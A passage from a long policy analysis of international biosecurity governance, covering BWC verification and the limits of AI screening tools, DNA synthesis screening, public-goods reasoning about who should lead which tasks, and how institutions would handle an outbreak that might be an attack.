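Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said AI could help governments complete their annual forms, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and investigate attacks, and improve DNA screening. He mentioned verification near the end of his remarks, without connecting it to AI, and called for "new thinking" on how to increase confidence in compliance. Officials from three other departments spoke mostly about medicine, disease monitoring and standards for AI. The Trench reports that they avoided a campaigner's questions about how anyone would test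 such a system or keep confidence in it. The United States submitted no working paper on the subject to the December meetings.

In August 2026, American and German officials in Geneva presented AI tools for carrying out the treaty. These tools are useful but much more limited than the system Trump announced. In the formal talks that same week, the United States questioned whether any verification measures should be legally binding. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, although it can help them collect and compare information under existing rules.

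### A hundred false alarms

Covert weapons laboratories are presumably very rare, which creates a problem for any screening tool. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 10,000 biological facilities worth watching and that five of them are secretly making weapons. An excellent tool might catch 95 per cent of the covert facilities and wrongly flag only 1 per cent of the lawful ones.

The tool will flag about five covert facilities (95 per cent of five is 4.75). It will also flag about 100 lawful ones (1 per cent of 9,995), and it would flag about that many even if no country were cheating. Nobody can tell from the list of 105 facilities which five are weapons sites, and any one of them has only about a 1 in 22 chance of being one.

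| Illustrative arrangement | Covert sites flagged | Lawful sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool with 1 per cent false alarms | About 5 | About 100 | 1 in 22 |
| One tool with 0.1 per cent false alarms | About 5 | About 10 | 1 in 3 |
| Two independent checks, each with 1 per cent false alarms, that must agree | 4 or 5 | About 1 | 4 in 5 |

The third arrangement shows why the VEREX experts were right to consider combinations of measures. A second check removes nearly all the false alarms if it is independent of the first. Two AI models that read the same publications and satellite images will tend to make the same mistakes, while a tool that reads publications and an inspector who walks through the building are much more likely to make different ones.

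The tool is still valuable for deciding where to look, because it narrows 10,000 facilities to 105, few enough for inspectors or intelligence analysts to examine. Most cases would probably end with a telephone call and an ordinary explanation. A flag alone would be very poor grounds for an accusation, because a government that accused every flagged facility would be wrong about 95 per cent of the time. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, likewise conclude that AI can assist analysts but cannot replace human judgement when the consequences are so serious.

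A real tool would probably do worse than this one. Developers usually measure error rates on cases where they know the answer, and they have only a few known state programmes to learn from, most of them decades old. A model trained to recognise Biopreparat might miss a small laboratory that ordered its DNA through a front company. Nobody could check the 95 per cent figure, because any programmes the tool missed would remain secret.

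### Planted evidence

The example also assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the tool. A government with a secret programme could keep its scientists publishing harmless papers, build on a site that already has a vaccine plant and spread its purchases among many buyers. It might also set off false alarms at innocent facilities until inspectors got tired of responding.

A hostile state could also plant evidence against a rival. It might forge purchase orders, post a fake laboratory report or create a network of websites that repeat one false claim, so that a tool counts them as several sources. Generative AI makes this easier. The Trench's *Evidence Poisoning* observes that recent allegations about chemical and biological weapons have come with information warfare, in which one side calls the evidence fake and the other insists that it is true. Curveball needed only a good story and an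 audience that wanted to believe it, and a false claim might be even harder to discredit if it came from a computer with a probability attached.

Smith and colleagues discuss one partial remedy, a shared digital ledger that stores a coded fingerprint and timestamp for each document. Anyone could later confirm that a declaration or export certificate had not changed. The ledger would not stop someone from submitting a false document, so inspectors would still need to trace important evidence back to a person, shipment or sample they could examine.

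Accused governments would also want to know how the tool reached its answer. If American companies built the model and American agencies supplied its secret data, Russia and China would reject any finding against them, and other countries could not easily judge whether the rejection was justified. The BWC has no procedure for examining or contesting such a finding. Smith and colleagues warn that without common standards for choosing data and testing models, AI could increase disagreement about compliance. Members could reduce such disagreement by testing tools together on invented cases and by giving the accused state the evidence behind a finding, although intelligence agencies would often refuse to release their evidence.

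### Full verification, partial assurance or none

Supporters of *full verification*, including China, want a binding system of declarations, routine visits and investigations run by a permanent organisation. Their best argument is fairness. At present a few powerful countries decide who is cheating from secret intelligence, which can be badly wrong, as it was about Iraq. A common system would apply the same rules to American, Russian and Iranian laboratories and give small countries evidence of their own.

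Opponents of verification think that having none is better than having a system that creates false confidence. They argue that a country that cheats could pass its inspections and cite the result as proof of innocence, while honest countries paid for the visits and exposed their secrets. The Soviet case supports them up to a point, since a government that controls a large territory and its own police can hide a laboratory from almost anyone. But this is an argument against certifying countries as innocent. Inspectors could instead report what they had seen, where they had been refused access and which questions remained open.

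A middle position, *partial assurance*, aims to make cheating harder and more likely to be discovered, without claiming to catch every case. The historical record fits this view best. Visits exposed weak cover stories in Russia, trade records and persistent questioning exposed Al Hakam, and defectors provided information that these methods could not. A government planning a large programme would have to worry about all of these at once. A small programme might escape them, so partial assurance would not remove the need for intelligence or for the defences that alliances want.

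The amount of assurance governments need depends on what they intend to do with it. Revill notes a gap between what is now technically possible and what BWC members are willing to accept, and AI does little to close it. A country that keeps inspectors out of its military laboratories to protect its secrets is unlikely to give a foreign AI system access to the laboratories' records.

### The proposed verification group

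CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), a report from the February session, describes a clear consensus among BWC members that the 2027 review conference should establish an open-ended working group on compliance and verification. "Open-ended" means that every member may take part.

Under the BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft, a new group would develop concrete measures to build confidence in compliance and to detect and deter violations. It would consider on-site and off-site methods, compulsory declarations, rapid investigations and whether the treaty needs a dedicated organisation. It would also study how measures work in combination, as VEREX did. Its members would meet for perhaps 20 days a year and decide by consensus. The draft has no specific provisions on AI, but the group would study how new science could make verification easier or harder.

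The longest dispute is over the phrase "possible legally-binding measures" in the mandate. Delegates chose this wording in 2022 to avoid prejudging the outcome. Some now object to "possible" because they think no voluntary system can verify anything. Others reply that a system with a binding core could have voluntary additions. In February the Dutch diplomat Bastiaan Blaauw consulted the delegations and concluded that the chair's original wording was still the best basis for agreement. CBW Events reported that the United States raised questions about "legally-binding" again in August.

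The case for binding measures is stronger, at least for visits and investigations, because a government with something to hide could decline a voluntary visit without breaking any rule, and other members would learn little from the refusal. A voluntary system would be easier to join, though, and might improve the annual declarations.

Members also disagree about which promises to verify. In February the United States wanted to focus on the ban in Article I and the requirement in Article II that states destroy any weapons they have. Some countries wanted to include the right to technology under Article X, so that the system would check suppliers as well as suspected violators. Others pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions, such as the ban on helping anyone else get the weapons. India later asked that any arrangement treat all members equally.

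The Netherlands found a partial solution on the last day of the August session. Its text lists three subjects that follow the structure of Article I: prohibited activities, agents and toxins including their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, the Dutch facilitator told delegates that the wording deliberately left experts some freedom. Nobody objected, and almost all the paragraphs on the new group's subjects then had provisional agreement. Delegates left the argument over legal status for the December session.

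If that session fails, the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate will still exist, because members have repeatedly stated that the newer talks do not replace it. Reviving the mandate would take a political decision that the United States has opposed for 25 years.

Willing governments could test sooner whether AI helps inspectors, because trials would require no consensus. The October draft encourages them to hold trial inspections with their own industries and report the results. They could hide a mock weapons project among several ordinary laboratories, give an AI tool to one of two inspection teams, and count what each team found and how many innocent laboratories it accused. These trials would be cheap and would replace the invented error rates with some measured ones.

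## Which tasks need every country and which a few can do

Economists treat protection from epidemics as a *public good*. One country's freedom from smallpox doesn't reduce any other country's, and nobody can exclude a country from the benefit once the virus is gone. Each government therefore has a reason to let others pay, which economists call *free-riding*. A state can get round this problem at home by taxing its citizens, but no authority can tax the world's governments.

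The damage from free-riding depends on how separate efforts combine. Economists usually just added them up, until Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other cases. If countries make efforts x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, the protection X that they all share may be any of these:

- **Summation:** X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Each contribution adds to the total.
- **Weakest link:** X = the smallest x. The least careful country sets the result for everyone.
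- **Best shot:** X = the largest x. One success serves all.

Suppose four countries make efforts of 1, 5, 5 and 9. They get 20 units of protection in a summation task, 1 in a weakest-link task and 9 in a best-shot task. If the country at 9 raises its effort to 12, the weakest-link result is still 1. A donor who wants to improve that result has to spend money in the country making the least effort.

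Hirshleifer found that free-riding does less harm in weakest-link tasks than in summation tasks, and more harm in best-shot tasks. A country that does too little in a weakest-link task may also lower its own protection, while in a best-shot task each country can wait for another to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this pattern in experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

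This is encouraging only if every country wants the result and can afford its share. Countries also need to know how much effort is enough. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) ran laboratory games in which players did not know the target they had to reach. The uncertainty was especially harmful in weakest-link games, because nobody could make up for one low contributor.

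In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link task, because a pathogen released in any country endangers the rest. Each government gets only a fraction of the benefit of its own prevention and can't rely on others to stop an attack. Barrett therefore expects governments to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

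### One careless supplier in a hundred

DNA screening looks like a pure weakest-link task. If 99 of 100 suppliers screen perfectly and a buyer knows which one does not, the buyer will order from that one, and screening by the other 99 will not prevent the purchase.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by Sentinel Bio staff for the American think tank IFP, disputes this reasoning and defends the funder's target of 80 per cent coverage. It argues that this much screening would greatly reduce the risk if buyers could not tell which suppliers screened. A refused buyer might also face a police inquiry, and that prospect would deter some people from trying.

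A simplified example shows how much depends on these conditions. It assumes that screening never fails and that a determined buyer keeps trying until they succeed or the police stop them.

| Suppliers that screen | Success if the buyer knows who does not | Success if the buyer can't tell and nobody reports refusals | Success if the buyer can't tell and police stop half of those refused |
|---|---|---|---|
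| 30 per cent | Certain | Certain in the end | 82 per cent |
| 50 per cent | Certain | Certain in the end | 67 per cent |
| 80 per cent | Certain | Certain in the end | 33 per cent |
| 90 per cent | Certain | Certain in the end | 18 per cent |

Wider coverage helps against such a buyer only if suppliers report the orders they refuse and somebody follows up. Sentinel Bio's own model, built with the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande, also includes deterrence and imperfect screening. In it, raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly only after 50 or 60 per cent.

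IFP compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police to trace stolen cars. Fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, but thieves could not tell which, so car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it. The comparison is helpful but a little too comforting, because a large fall in car theft is a success even if thieves still take thousands of cars, whereas one dangerous order that gets through might be enough for a catastrophe. It is also harder to hide which suppliers screen than which cars have transmitters.

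Still, IFP's argument means that fewer governments have to act. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA: 33 per cent in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the EU. Laws in those three places, if fully enforced, would cover 69 per cent of the companies, and voluntary screening elsewhere would have to supply the rest of the 80 per cent. The task is therefore less demanding than a true weakest-link one, though the careless suppliers still matter most.

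### What the tests found

Only about a tenth of known suppliers visibly screen orders, well short of that target, and tests suggest that screening systems don't always work. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed lightly disguised orders for hazardous genetic material, nearly all the screening practices in use in October 2023 failed to reject them, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC).

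Specialists have argued about the methods of such tests. IFP reports that several unpublished studies support the general conclusion that screening would not stop a determined buyer. Keeping these studies private avoids revealing specific weaknesses, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

Suppliers need to communicate with each other to catch a dangerous order that has been split between them. Chan and colleagues describe a study by Edison and others in which several companies supplied pieces that no rule controlled individually but that together corresponded to controlled agents. Each company could follow its own rules and still miss the danger, because none of them saw the whole order. Bringing every supplier up to the standard of the best would not solve this unless they also communicated.

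Existing screening tools also could not reliably detect hazardous proteins that Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues redesigned on a computer using openly available AI software (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, 2025). They tested more than 75,000 variants, according to the WBHM public radio report *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

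The team, which included people from DNA suppliers and makers of screening software, then developed and deployed fixes. The trade publication GlobalSpec reports that the updated tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences. Nobody had made the proteins, so a missed sequence would not necessarily encode a working toxin. A later laboratory study of harmless stand-in proteins found that similar redesigns did not reliably keep the original proteins' function.

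*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a July 2026 follow-up by Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, was also fairly reassuring. It tested four updated tools on short fragments of redesigned sequences. Two performed well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. But the tools still differed from one another, and all of them rely on some resemblance to known hazards. Wittmann and colleagues warn that the tools will fail if AI learns to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

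Finding the fix was a best-shot task, because one team's work could improve the software that many companies use. Installing it is much closer to a weakest-link task, since a supplier that never updates its software, or never had any, is as easy to get past as before.

Benchtop synthesisers could multiply such gaps, because every laboratory with one becomes its own supplier. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* notes that the 2024 American framework did not bind privately funded buyers, and neither does its replacement. IFP says few of the machines are in use so far, but nobody works full-time on securing them.

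### Narrowing the gap

Shared alerts would deal most directly with orders divided among suppliers. Suppliers could send records to a clearinghouse that looks for related orders, and IFP reports that early work on one has begun. Suppliers don't want competitors to see what their customers are designing, but software such as SecureDNA can check a sequence against a list of hazards without revealing the sequence or the list. A clearinghouse would need the main suppliers to take part and legal permission to share data. A few governments could give that permission without waiting for a treaty.

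Equipment makers are easier to regulate than the laboratories that buy from them because there are far fewer makers. American and European officials already want screening built into the machines. Chan and colleagues also recommend making that screening tamper-resistant, checking who is using each machine and keeping the software up to date. Requiring this now would be much cheaper than recalling thousands of machines later.

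Customer checks are getting cheaper. In a study that IFP cites, checking a customer with AI assistance cost $1.18, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. IFP favours a credential that scientists earn once and use with every supplier. This would save honest customers a lot of trouble, but anyone who stole a credential could use it everywhere, so suppliers would still need to check what each person ordered.

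Trade conditions already put some pressure on foreign suppliers. A German supplier interviewed for IFP had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. The bill before the US Congress would add audits and adversarial testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments restricted trade with countries that stayed out and, from 1990, compensated developing countries for the extra cost of complying. Barrett credits this combination with getting developing countries to join. A similar bargain might work for DNA screening, but the payments would be essential, because many developing countries already resent export controls on biotechnology and would see trade limits without money as another such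 restriction.

The money involved need not be large. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which describes the SecureDNA approach, suggests that free screening could win over governments that now fear screening would put their own companies at a disadvantage. Donors can also attach conditions to research grants. NTI's *Improving Biosecurity with A Three-legged Stool Approach* describes a compact whose signatories promise to consider biosafety and biosecurity when deciding what to fund.

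Smallpox eradication shows that such spending can pay off well, but that governments are reluctant to provide it. Eradication was a weakest-link task, because the virus had to disappear from every country. International assistance came to about $98 million over some ten years, and Barrett puts the benefit at about $1.35 billion a year. But the poor countries where the disease remained paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders, and voluntary contributions from elsewhere were "miserly".

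### Fewer laboratories to guard

Laboratory accidents are slightly different, because they don't happen only at the least secure laboratory. Every laboratory adds to the total risk, but the worst ones can account for much of it. Suppose that 49 laboratories each have a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious escape in a given year and one more has a 5 per cent chance. The chance of at least one escape is about 9.5 per cent. Halving the risk at the worst laboratory reduces this to 7.2 per cent, slightly lower than the 7.3 per cent achieved by halving it at all the other 49.

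A thief or a dishonest employee can choose the least secure laboratory, so theft is closer to a weakest-link problem. Inspectors should concentrate on the laboratories with the worst safeguards, which may not be in poor countries. The last person to die of smallpox, in 1978, was a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, where a laboratory kept the virus.

After that death, WHO persuaded governments to destroy their smallpox stocks or send them to one of two approved laboratories, in the United States and the Soviet Union. That left fewer collections to guard. The same approach could work for other pathogens that few scientists need, but not for common ones that hospitals must study locally.

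### Twenty chances to notice an outbreak

Early detection can be a best-shot task, because one country that spots a new disease can warn the others. This means that many weak surveillance systems can together form a good one. Suppose that 20 countries each have an independent 10 per cent chance of catching an outbreak early. The chance that all 20 miss it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so at least one catches it about 88 per cent of the time.

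But countries' chances of detecting an outbreak are unlikely to be independent. Many laboratories use similar tests for the same known pathogens, so an agent that one country misses will probably be missed by its neighbours too. Suppose the standard tests can't detect the agent in half of all outbreaks, and each country has a 20 per cent chance of catching the other half. Each country's average is still 10 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 20 countries succeeds falls to about 49 per cent. Adding 20 more countries with the same tests would raise it only to 50 per cent, whereas 40 independent systems would succeed more than 98 per cent of the time. It would be better to fund a few laboratories that sequence everything than to fund more laboratories that run the usual tests.

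The country where an outbreak starts has the first chance to detect it, and other countries can detect it only after travellers have spread the disease. This is a strong argument for helping countries that have no suitable laboratories.

Surveillance also depends on countries reporting the outbreaks they notice. Barrett recalls that Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret, which let it spread abroad. The health regulations of the time required reports of only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to disclose it. If each country in the independent example had only an even chance of reporting what it found, the 88 per cent would fall to 64 per cent. The present regulations require much broader reporting, and the benefits governments get for complying are also part of the surveillance system.

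### One recipe, billions of doses

Working out how to make a vaccine is the clearest best-shot task in biological defence. An American charity funded the research behind both the Salk and Sabin polio vaccines, which countries around the world have used. Barrett explains that one country will probably supply such a good if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. This makes Hirshleifer's result less discouraging, because a rich country with enough to lose can act alone. It may still spend less than would be best for the world, since it has little reason to count the benefit to others.

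An engineered virus that threatened Washington or Beijing would easily meet Barrett's condition, but a disease confined to poor countries would not. Barrett cites an estimate from 2000 that only a tenth of global health research money went to the 90 per cent of disease that affected the world's poorest people. The lack of an approved vaccine for Bundibugyo Ebola in 2026 suggests the problem persists. For such diseases, several countries have to pool their money, as European governments did to build the CERN physics laboratory.

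They should also fund more than one attempt, because a promising vaccine may fail in trials. Several teams using the same technology may all fail for the same reason, so it is safer to fund groups that use different methods, just as it is safer for surveillance laboratories to use different tests.

Making vaccine doses is a summation task, since each factory adds to the supply. A coalition can therefore design a vaccine in a few weeks and still leave most of the world waiting for doses, which is why the sharing rules that countries are negotiating at WHO matter so much.

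### Several authorities at once

Most of these tasks need institutions at more than one level. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued that this can be a strength. In *polycentric* governance, several authorities make rules for their own areas, which may overlap, and no single body is in charge of them all. In the 1970s, Ostrom and her colleagues found that small American police departments often served their neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, although some specialised work, such as running crime laboratories, suited a larger scale.

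Ostrom later applied the idea to climate change, arguing that cities, companies and national governments could start to act without waiting for a global treaty. They would learn from one another's experiments and build trust by showing they were doing their part. DNA screening has developed in much the same way. An industry group, a standards body, research funders and several governments have each made rules, all of which would stay in place if talks in Geneva failed.

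Ostrom recognised that activities might move to places with weaker rules and that inconsistent policies could cause trouble. Critics add that overlapping authority makes it unclear who is responsible. If a dangerous order ships, the supplier can blame its software, the software company can blame the official list of hazards, and the regulator can say that an auditor approved them all. Steph Guerra of RAND told Owens that the threat requires a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches", but this works only if nobody becomes less careful because they are relying on the other layers.

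Overlapping responsibility is useful for detection, where a second surveillance network may catch what the first one missed. It is more dangerous when somebody has to stop a particular shipment, because each authority may assume that another has checked it. Governments could make the supplier legally answerable for every order it ships, whatever screening software it bought, and treat other checks as a backup. They could likewise name one national regulator for each laboratory.

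### Who should do what

The table gives a rough division of labour on this basis.

| Task | How efforts combine | Who should lead | What others should contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning biological weapons | Close to weakest link | Global bodies | National laws |
| Screening DNA orders | Close to weakest link, unless buyers can't tell who screens | National governments, starting with the largest markets | A common standard, shared alerts, free tools |
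| Securing laboratories | Risks add up, but the worst laboratories dominate | National regulators | Money and training from richer states |
| Detecting outbreaks | Best shot, with an advantage near the source | National networks reporting to WHO | Different methods, rewards for reporting |
| Designing vaccines | Best shot | A rich state or a coalition | Samples from the affected country |
| Making doses | Summation | Coalitions and regional bodies | Supply contracts agreed beforehand |

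Global bodies are most useful for setting minimum duties that every country should accept, including obeying the ban on biological weapons and reporting outbreaks. They don't have to run the work themselves, and usually lack the staff to. Coalitions are better at expensive projects in which one success helps everyone, provided that they agree in advance to share the result. National governments have to do most of the enforcement.

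This division of tasks would change current priorities most in DNA screening. The United States, China and the EU could cover more than two-thirds of suppliers of gene-length DNA with their own laws, though a worldwide agreement would still be welcome. At the same time, they could start a clearinghouse for suspicious orders and pay for screening in countries that can't afford it. These measures would protect each of the three, so asking for them is more realistic than asking the three to pay for a purely global benefit.

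## Would the institutions act together if an outbreak might be an attack?

Dividing biosecurity work between national agencies, alliances and global bodies helps only if each knows when to hand a problem to another. An outbreak that might be an attack would severely test whether they do.

An imaginary case shows where the handover could fail. Suppose that on a Monday, hospitals in Lisbon, Dakar and São Paulo admit healthy young adults with a severe pneumonia that no standard test identifies. Portugal belongs to NATO and the EU, while Senegal and Brazil belong to neither. On Wednesday a laboratory in Lisbon sequences the virus and finds a stretch of genetic material that looks engineered and is absent from the virus's known relatives.

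### Three cities in one week

For the first two days, health officials handle the outbreak. The three governments must notify WHO within the deadlines in the health regulations, and Portugal must also warn other EU countries through the EU's alert system. Doctors isolate patients and trace their contacts. Each government can close schools or stop flights on its own territory, but WHO can only advise.

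Portugal should pass the sequence from Lisbon on to WHO, because the health regulations apply to outbreaks of any origin. But its intelligence service may prefer to keep quiet while it looks for whoever made the virus. The regulations do not oblige Portugal to tell the UN's disarmament office or its NATO allies, and the BWC's routine way of reporting unusual outbreaks is an annual form.

Evidence that a pathogen was engineered doesn't prove an attack. Jakob, Kloth and Mergler (2024) point out in *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* that such a pathogen could have escaped from a laboratory doing legitimate research.

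By the second week, police in Lisbon have opened a criminal inquiry, and Senegal and Brazil may open their own. INTERPOL can pass messages between the three countries' police forces but can't direct them. Portugal can ask for consultations in NATO and supplies from the EU, while Senegal and Brazil turn to WHO and their regional health bodies. If an ally has given Portugal secret intelligence about a suspect, Portugal may not be free to share it with Senegal or Brazil. WHO can compare the three outbreaks as a medical problem, but its 2024 framework for studying the origins of outbreaks excludes deliberate release.

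Somebody then has to decide whether to call the outbreak an attack. UN investigators can't start until a government alleges that someone has used a biological weapon, and a government that only suspects an attack may not want to say so. The case could go for weeks without either the health or the security system taking responsibility for it.

| Time | Who must report | Who may investigate | Who may order action | What could go wrong |
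|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 3 | Health ministries to WHO; Portugal also to the EU | Hospitals and public health laboratories | Each government at home | Portugal keeps the signs of engineering secret |
| Days 4 to 14 | The same ministries, with updates | National police and intelligence services; WHO, with the government's consent | The same governments; NATO's council for its own forces | Three inquiries hold different evidence |
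| Week 3 onwards | The same ministries; no new duty to security bodies | UN weapons investigators, if a state alleges an attack | The UN Security Council, unless a permanent member vetoes it | Everyone is suspicious but nobody makes an allegation |

### What the BWC offers

Under Article V of the BWC, members promise to consult each other about problems with the treaty, and any member can call a meeting of all of them. Cuba called one in 1997, when it accused the United States of spreading a crop pest over the island, and Russia called another in 2022. Neither meeting reached a definite conclusion, because everyone present had to agree, including the accuser and the accused. The procedure is also too slow for an epidemic. Russia asked for its meeting at the end of June, but most of the discussion took place in September.

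Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention lets a member that thinks another has broken the treaty complain to the Security Council and submit its evidence. The Council may then start an investigation, and all members have promised to cooperate with it. Article VII obliges members to help a country that asks for assistance, if the Council decides that a violation has exposed that country to danger. Any permanent member of the Council can block either decision.

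In the imaginary outbreak, Senegal might need ventilators long before the Council could agree that anyone had violated the BWC. The treaty's members foresaw this, and their review conferences have said that countries could send emergency help while the Council was deciding. This is sensible, but such help is voluntary, and Senegal could get as much by asking friendly countries directly.

### Investigators who need an invitation

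The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism (UNSGM) does not depend on the Security Council. Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged use of biological or chemical weapons, whether or not it is the victim. The Secretary-General should decide within 24 hours whether to investigate and, if so, send a team within another 48. A government can also ask for an investigation to clear its own name. Armenia did this in 1992 after Azerbaijan accused it of using chemical weapons, and the team found no evidence that Armenia had used them.

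The investigators take samples, interview patients and witnesses, and record everyone who handles the evidence. Two laboratories analyse the samples, and a third can help if they disagree. Jakob and colleagues explain that even a scientifically useful automated test may be unsuitable, because outsiders can't easily see how it reached its result. An accused government would use that to dispute the finding.

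The mechanism has no permanent inspectors. Governments nominate people and laboratories to a roster. In July 2026 it had 649 experts for field missions, 139 senior consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). Few of the experts have trained together. UNODA has held seven basic courses since 2022, and the latest, in Johannesburg, had 16 participants. If the others were about the same size, fewer than one in five people on the roster have taken the course.

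Germany has organised two full exercises. The second, which ended in Berlin in 2022, simulated the investigation of a biological attack. The mechanism worked, but the organisers found that it could use more people skilled in interviewing, communication and media analysis. UNODA scheduled a smaller pilot simulation in Brindisi, Italy, for the week of 30 November 2026.

A greater weakness is that the team can't enter a country without its government's consent. In 1981 the United States alleged that its enemies were using toxins and chemicals in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The accused governments kept the UN's experts out, and the inquiry was inconclusive. Independent scientists later concluded that the "yellow rain" in the Southeast Asian reports was probably bee droppings. In 2013 the team arrived in Syria five months after the first request. The team was already in Damascus when the suburb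 of Ghouta was attacked that August, and it confirmed that sarin had been used.

No Secretary-General has yet used the mechanism for a suspected attack with a virus or bacterium. Such a case would be harder to investigate than Ghouta because most pathogens, unlike sarin, occur in nature. If Portugal, Senegal and Brazil all invited the investigators, they could probably establish where the first patients caught the disease. But they would also need a fourth country's permission if the evidence led to a laboratory there. Their mandate covers only the use of weapons, so they could not investigate a suspected accident or a secret programme whose weapons had not been used.

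Russia has tried to reduce the mechanism's independence. In 2020 it proposed a UN resolution under which only the BWC's procedures would apply to alleged biological attacks. This would have brought in the Security Council, where permanent members have vetoes. The draft failed, with 31 votes in favour, 67 against and 63 abstentions. Iran supported the draft as a whole but opposed the part about the Council, which it thinks Western countries dominate.

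### Russia's complaint about Ukraine

Governments have tried to use Article VI only once, over Russia's accusations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Russia raised them at four formal Security Council meetings between March and mid-October 2022, as Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) recounts. At the Article V meeting in Geneva, Ukraine and the United States answered the accusations in detail, but Russia said it still had questions. On 24 October it sent the Council a formal complaint with a draft resolution.

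The draft would have set up a commission of inquiry made up of all 15 Council members, to report by 30 November. On 2 November Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The draft fell well short of the nine votes it needed, so the votes against it were not technically vetoes.

The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* (2022) records members' reasons for abstaining, which are more informative than the result. Mexico said that Russia had not supplied the evidence Article VI requires and that no commission could do the work in 28 days. Norway objected that Russia had written the resolution on its own complaint. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on what should trigger an Article VI inquiry before the Council set a precedent.

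The Council was right not to send diplomats on a four-week inquiry into claims without credible evidence. But its members didn't settle how much evidence would justify an inquiry or who should carry it out. A country with a genuine complaint would have to argue about both while people were falling ill. If it accused a permanent member, it would also face a veto.

### The records China did not share

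COVID-19 was a long test of how the health system handles a related problem, an outbreak of disputed origin. The serious dispute is between natural infection from animals and a laboratory accident, not an attack.

International and Chinese scientists began a joint study in China in January 2021, about a year after the first known cases. Their March report called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely. Tedros, the WHO's director-general, was not satisfied and said the team had reported difficulty getting raw data (McGregor, 2021, *WHO says its own report on COVID origin is inadequate*).

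WHO then appointed an advisory group of 27 experts, which met 52 times and published its main report in June 2025. The group concluded that the available evidence pointed to an animal source, either bats or another species that had caught the virus from them, but it could not fully evaluate every hypothesis. WHO (2025) states that China had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety in the city's laboratories.

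China's National Health Commission replied that the group had found no new evidence and had said nothing to contradict the 2021 study. It also complained of "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals", according to CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025). The experts were also divided. A Brazilian member resigned, and members from Russia, China and Cambodia left their names off the report, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

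WHO had the scientists and the support of its members, but it couldn't make a government open its records. Closer ties with the UN's disarmament office would not have changed this, and might have made China more defensive. Starting the investigation earlier could have helped, because witnesses forget and laboratories throw samples away.

### Rehearsals for a deliberate pandemic

Since 2019, NTI and the Munich Security Conference have run *tabletop exercises* for senior officials and experts, who discuss how they would respond to an invented crisis as the organisers reveal more of it. The first began with an outbreak in a fictional country called Vestia. NTI reports that it exposed major gaps in how health and security officials coordinate, share information and work out who is responsible. The experts disagreed about whether the UN needs a permanent coordinator for such events, and about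 how much effort should go into finding the culprits while the epidemic was still spreading.

In February 2022, NTI's fourth exercise brought together 22 leaders from public health, biotechnology, security and philanthropy. According to NTI, the conclusion was that the world's means of assessing outbreaks of uncertain origin are inadequate.

In the scenario for the February 2025 exercise, an extremist group used AI to engineer a new enterovirus, a member of the family that includes polio, and the resulting pandemic caused more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths. NTI concluded that such misuse is "a plausible near-term risk". In its report on the exercise, NTI (2025) added that the BWC lacks the capabilities and agility to manage the problem.

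These exercises are better evidence about institutions than about AI. The organisers chose the virus and the death toll, so the figure of 60 million deaths isn't evidence of what a real group could do. NTI also promotes some of the remedies that its exercises recommend. Still, different groups of participants kept getting stuck on how to establish the source of an outbreak, as did the real inquiry into COVID-19.

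A newer exercise, organised by CEPI, RAND and the Brown Pandemic Center, concentrated on vaccines and medicines. Health and defence leaders from four continents worked through a simulated outbreak at a conference in Malaysia in June 2026. CEPI's *New models of health-defence collaboration* explains that the two sides used to prepare for different lists of pathogens. Both can now support the 100 Days Mission, an international goal of having a vaccine within 100 days of identifying any new threat. Vaccine research is probably the easiest area for them to cooperate in, because armies can pay for it without sending soldiers to work near patients.

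The exercises would be more useful if they included the people who would take the calls in a real outbreak. Duty officers from WHO, UNODA, NATO and a few health ministries could spend two days on the same imaginary outbreak, using their real telephone lists and legal powers. They would soon find out which of each other's numbers they were missing.

### A team for doubtful cases

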